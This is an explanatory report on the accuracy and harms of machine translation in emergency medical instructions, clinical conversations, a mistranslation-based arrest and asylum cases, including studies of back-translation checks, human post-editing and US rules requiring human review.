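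*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) tested translations of 20 common instructions into seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers, none of them health workers or professional linguists, read the translations and explained in English what they meant. The translations kept the overall meaning in 82.5% of cases. The rate was highest for Spanish (94%), followed by Tagalog (90%), Korean (82.5%), Chinese (82%), Vietnamese (77.5%), Farsi (67.5%) and Armenian (55%). Only two people read the Armenian versions, so the true rate for Armenian could be from about 38% to 71%.

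A machine translation into Armenian turned an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain into an instruction to take an anti-tank missile. A patient would notice that something was wrong. But the Chinese translation of a warning about Coumadin, a blood thinner, told the patient to stop eating soybeans, which sounds like ordinary dietary advice. Taira and colleagues rated the severity of errors but did not report what share could cause harm.

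### Newer systems

Hospitals can now choose from better translation systems, though published tests usually lag behind the systems available. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on discharge instructions in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*. Both were accurate for at least 90% of sentences in Spanish and Chinese. According to the review *Beyond translation*, accuracy in Russian was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. Carreras Tartak (2026) reports that physicians and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's Spanish translations of 100 emergency instructions to be accurate.

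In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found potentially harmful errors in translations by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot but none in ChatGPT-4's. They tested only four instructions in three languages, and the tools dated from September 2024, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT-4 was safe even then.

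In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) made a more useful comparison by also measuring how often professional translators made mistakes. They divided 34 instructions issued by a children's hospital in Seattle into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators scored each section without knowing whether a person or a program had translated it. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

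| Language | Sections with an impactful error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with an impactful error: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

These rates are much higher than those Khoong and colleagues found, partly because a section is longer than most sentences and partly because the rates include errors that only delay care. The figures for whole Spanish instructions are based on eight cases versus four, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the other three languages, the AI system was clearly worse.

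The hospital used a dedicated translation network from Microsoft, which its computing staff had preferred to a general language model partly because they feared hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues showed that this older kind of network can hallucinate too. We can't tell from the study whether a leading language model would have done better in Somali.

Doctors also use translation apps during conversations. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took 14 passages of doctors' speech from real appointments, including filler words such as "um". In early 2026, a researcher read them into the Google Translate app, which translated them into six languages, and trained interpreters translated the original recordings. A clinician found clinically significant errors in 33.3% of the app's translations and 4.8% of the interpreters'.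 The app's error rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese but 42.9% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili.

The gap between the app and the interpreters is large, but the test covered only 84 translations from each. After a joint trial on 20 passages, one researcher marked the app's errors and another marked the interpreters'. The clinician saw only the passages they had marked. If the app's marker was stricter, that would have widened the gap. Google released a new speech model in June, after this test.

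A purpose-built app did better in a simulation. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested an app from their own university on scripted English–Spanish appointments. Bilingual clinicians rated its accuracy of meaning at 4.70 out of 5, compared with 4.82 for certified interpreters, but its fluency at 3.72, compared with 4.86. A listener would have noticed the app's awkward delivery, but it was a poor guide to its accuracy.

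### An arrest over "good morning"

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because of a Facebook post. Police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested someone on suspicion of incitement and then released him, according to an AFP news agency report in Inquirer, *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The other details come from the newspaper Haaretz, and police would neither confirm nor deny them.

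Haaretz reported that a Palestinian man arrested by Israeli police had posted a picture of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked, with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation rendered the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, according to the Haaretz passage quoted in Language Log's *“Good morning” considered dangerous*. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that officers thought he was planning an attack.

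The cause of the mistranslation is unclear. Haaretz's explanation is that the word, when written in Latin letters, resembled a verb meaning "to hurt", although an Arabic speaker would not have confused the two. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* repeats this explanation, which Language Log found puzzling.

If Haaretz's account is correct, the police also erred by treating the translation as sufficient grounds for an arrest, when an officer who knew Arabic could have caught the error by reading two words of the original. A system that scans many posts for threats will mostly show officers the ones that look threatening, and some of these will look threatening only because they were mistranslated. Even a low error rate across all posts could therefore mean a high error rate among the posts that lead to action.

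### Asylum claims

An asylum applicant in the United States may tell the same story in interviews and in a written statement, and a judge may treat a contradiction between them as a reason to reject the claim. A small translation error can create such a contradiction.

The best-documented case concerns a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, she said in interviews that she had experienced an event alone, but her written application seemed to mention other people. A US court denied her asylum claim because the accounts didn't match. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the group Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents and found that an automatic translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

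Mirkhail is named and had seen the documents, so her account of the error is good evidence. It is less certain that the error alone decided the case. The AI Incident Database's record, *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, describes the error only as the alleged cause. None of these accounts identifies the translation tool.

Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes a second case. A survivor of domestic violence had written about abuse by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but can colloquially mean "my father". The translation used the literal meaning, and the authorities at first denied her asylum. The group says it eventually won both cases because its translators stepped in.

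The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) lists other errors that critics report, including names translated as months of the year. On PBS, the journalist Andrew Deck said a translator had found that the tools translated military ranks in Pashto and Dari poorly. A mistranslated rank could matter to Afghans whose asylum claims depend on having worked with US forces.

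Nearly all of this evidence comes from Respond Crisis Translation. The group is well placed to find such errors, but it also provides human translators and campaigns for their use. Its cases show how a mistranslation can damage a claim, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Why translating back can hide an error

Someone who can't read a translation will often use the program to translate it back into the original language, which sometimes reveals a mistake. For example, an "I" mistranslated as "we" would probably have come back as "we" in Pashto.

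But "mi jefe" would probably have passed this check. The program translates it into English as "my boss", which naturally translates back into Spanish as "mi jefe". The writer would see her own words again and conclude that the English was right. Using a different program to translate back might not help, because the Spanish phrase has two meanings and the English phrase has only one of them.

If the Czech translations that turned the two record-holding nurses into women were translated back into English, they would probably just say "nurses", with no sign of the mistake. Garbled Chinese may also come back as fluent English. A correct translation can look wrong if the program makes a mistake when translating it back.

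The check is also weak because the same system produces both translations, much as KataGo's blind spots persist when it plays itself. Facebook's Hebrew and English mistranslations of "good morning" seemed to confirm each other, although Facebook had produced both.

### What helped physicians decide

An alternative to translating the output back into the original language is an automatic quality estimate, such as the COMET-QE score, which researchers have used to look for hallucinations. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese.

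The physicians saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, each with Google Translate's Chinese version. They decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without help. In a second round with the same sentences, 35 physicians also saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw a label indicating whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. Three bilingual physicians had already judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate.

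The researchers scored each physician as

score = 100 × (1 / S) × Σ (± confidence / 5)

Here S is the number of sentences, and the sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. A physician who is right with a confidence of 4 and then wrong with a confidence of 2 scores 80 and −40, an average of 20. The quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation it rose only from 7.9 to 8.6.

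But back-translation worked better for the more dangerous errors. The table shows how many physicians correctly refused to hand over some of the bad translations.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the error | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
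| Cause of fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels were often too favourable. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate or greater risk, COMET-QE labelled two as keeping all of the meaning and five as keeping most of it. COMET-QE rates overall quality, so it can give a high rating to a translation that preserves nearly everything in a sentence except the instruction to stop taking a medicine. A physician who reads a back-translation can at least see which word has changed and judge whether it matters.

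As the last row of the table shows, more than two thirds of the physicians accepted a bad translation after seeing it translated back into English. They had little confidence in back-translation for clinical work, rating it 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the quality estimates. Mehandru and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on booking hotel rooms, in which back-translation made people much more confident but didn't improve the translations.

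Nearly half of the translations in the physicians' test were bad, because the researchers chose difficult sentences. When errors are rarer, a larger share of warnings are false. Suppose 80 of 1,000 translated sentences contain a harmful error, and a check catches 90% of these but also flags 15% of the others. It flags 72 harmful translations and 138 harmless ones, and misses eight. The doctor can't read any of the 210 flagged translations. Simpler wording helps in some cases, such as "stop taking" in place of "hold", but someone who knows both languages has to check the rest.

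### Human review

Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, measured how much a professional's corrections improve machine translations. They translated 20 instructions from a children's hospital into six languages in three ways: GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o followed by a professional editor, and a professional working from scratch. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then rated the translations without knowing how each had been produced.

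In Armenian, GPT-4o's translations scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, the professionals' 3.6 and the edited versions of GPT-4o's 3.9. Across all six languages, the edited versions scored about as well as the professional ones or better, and the raters preferred them more often, by 46.5% to 28.4%. Editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. It saved little time in Armenian, presumably because GPT-4o's version needed so much correction.

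The Somali results are less reassuring. GPT-4o's Somali was also poor, yet editing took only 3.9 minutes, and the edited versions were less complete and less fluent than the professional translations. The editor may have been fast, but an editor who starts from a finished text may also accept sentences that a translator working from scratch would never have written.

### The American rule on human review

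US law requires human review for some medical translations. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health-care law of 2010, prohibits discrimination in health programmes. The National Health Law Program (2024), a legal advocacy group, explains that this includes discrimination because of limited English. Under regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalised in 2024, a qualified human translator must check a machine translation in any of three situations:

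- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

HHS considered a request to require review of every machine translation but decided against it, according to the legal commentary publisher Mondaq. Many medical documents will still meet at least one of the conditions for review. Instructions for kidney medicine clearly do, though an appointment reminder might not.

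Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that HHS justified its proposal by saying every study it had reviewed found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". That was too sweeping, since Khoong and colleagues had concluded that doctors could use Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese if they took precautions.

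The requirement was still in force in June 2026. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reports that a federal court in Mississippi vacated other parts of the regulations in October 2025 and that HHS announced on 2 June 2026 that it would not enforce them. Those parts do not concern translation. They extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, as IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) also explains.

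Section 1557 applies only to health programmes, so it gives no protection to an asylum applicant whose statement goes before an immigration judge.

### When the alternative is no translation

The usual objection to such rules is that they would leave many patients with nothing they can read. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Martos and colleagues report that a professional translation may take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but usually takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home. Khoong calls Google Translate "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all" in HealthDay's *Can Google Help Bridge Language Gaps Between Doctors, Patients?* (2019).

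This argument is good for Spanish, where most sentences were already accurate in 2019, but much weaker for Somali, where 92% of the sections in Seattle contained an impactful error. Patients who receive only English instructions know they can't read them and may ask a relative or call the hospital, but a patient whose instructions wrongly say in clear Chinese to keep taking a medicine has no reason to ask anyone.

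Taira and colleagues recommend that doctors give patients the English instructions, have an interpreter explain them, by telephone if necessary, and ask patients to repeat them in their own words. Khoong and colleagues would also provide a machine translation, with a warning and the English original so that someone who reads English can check it later. The two teams measured almost the same accuracy in Spanish and Chinese. Their recommendations differ partly because Taira and colleagues also tested Armenian and Farsi.

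Human translators make mistakes too. In Seattle, professional translations had impactful errors in 7% to 20% of sections, depending on the language, and 20 of the 34 Chinese instructions contained at least one. Feinberg and colleagues found significant errors in 4.8% of the passages their interpreters translated. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that, in simulated appointments, programs that write up consultations copied interpreters' errors into the patient's notes.

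These rates are a reason not to assume that a human translation is safe, but human and machine translation are still not equal in languages other than Spanish. All these studies graded translations and did not follow patients, so they can't show how many people were harmed by either kind of error.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Of the 34 instructions from Seattle, 27 were templates that doctors can reuse for many patients. A professional translator has to translate each template only once, and a second translator can check it before any patient reads it.
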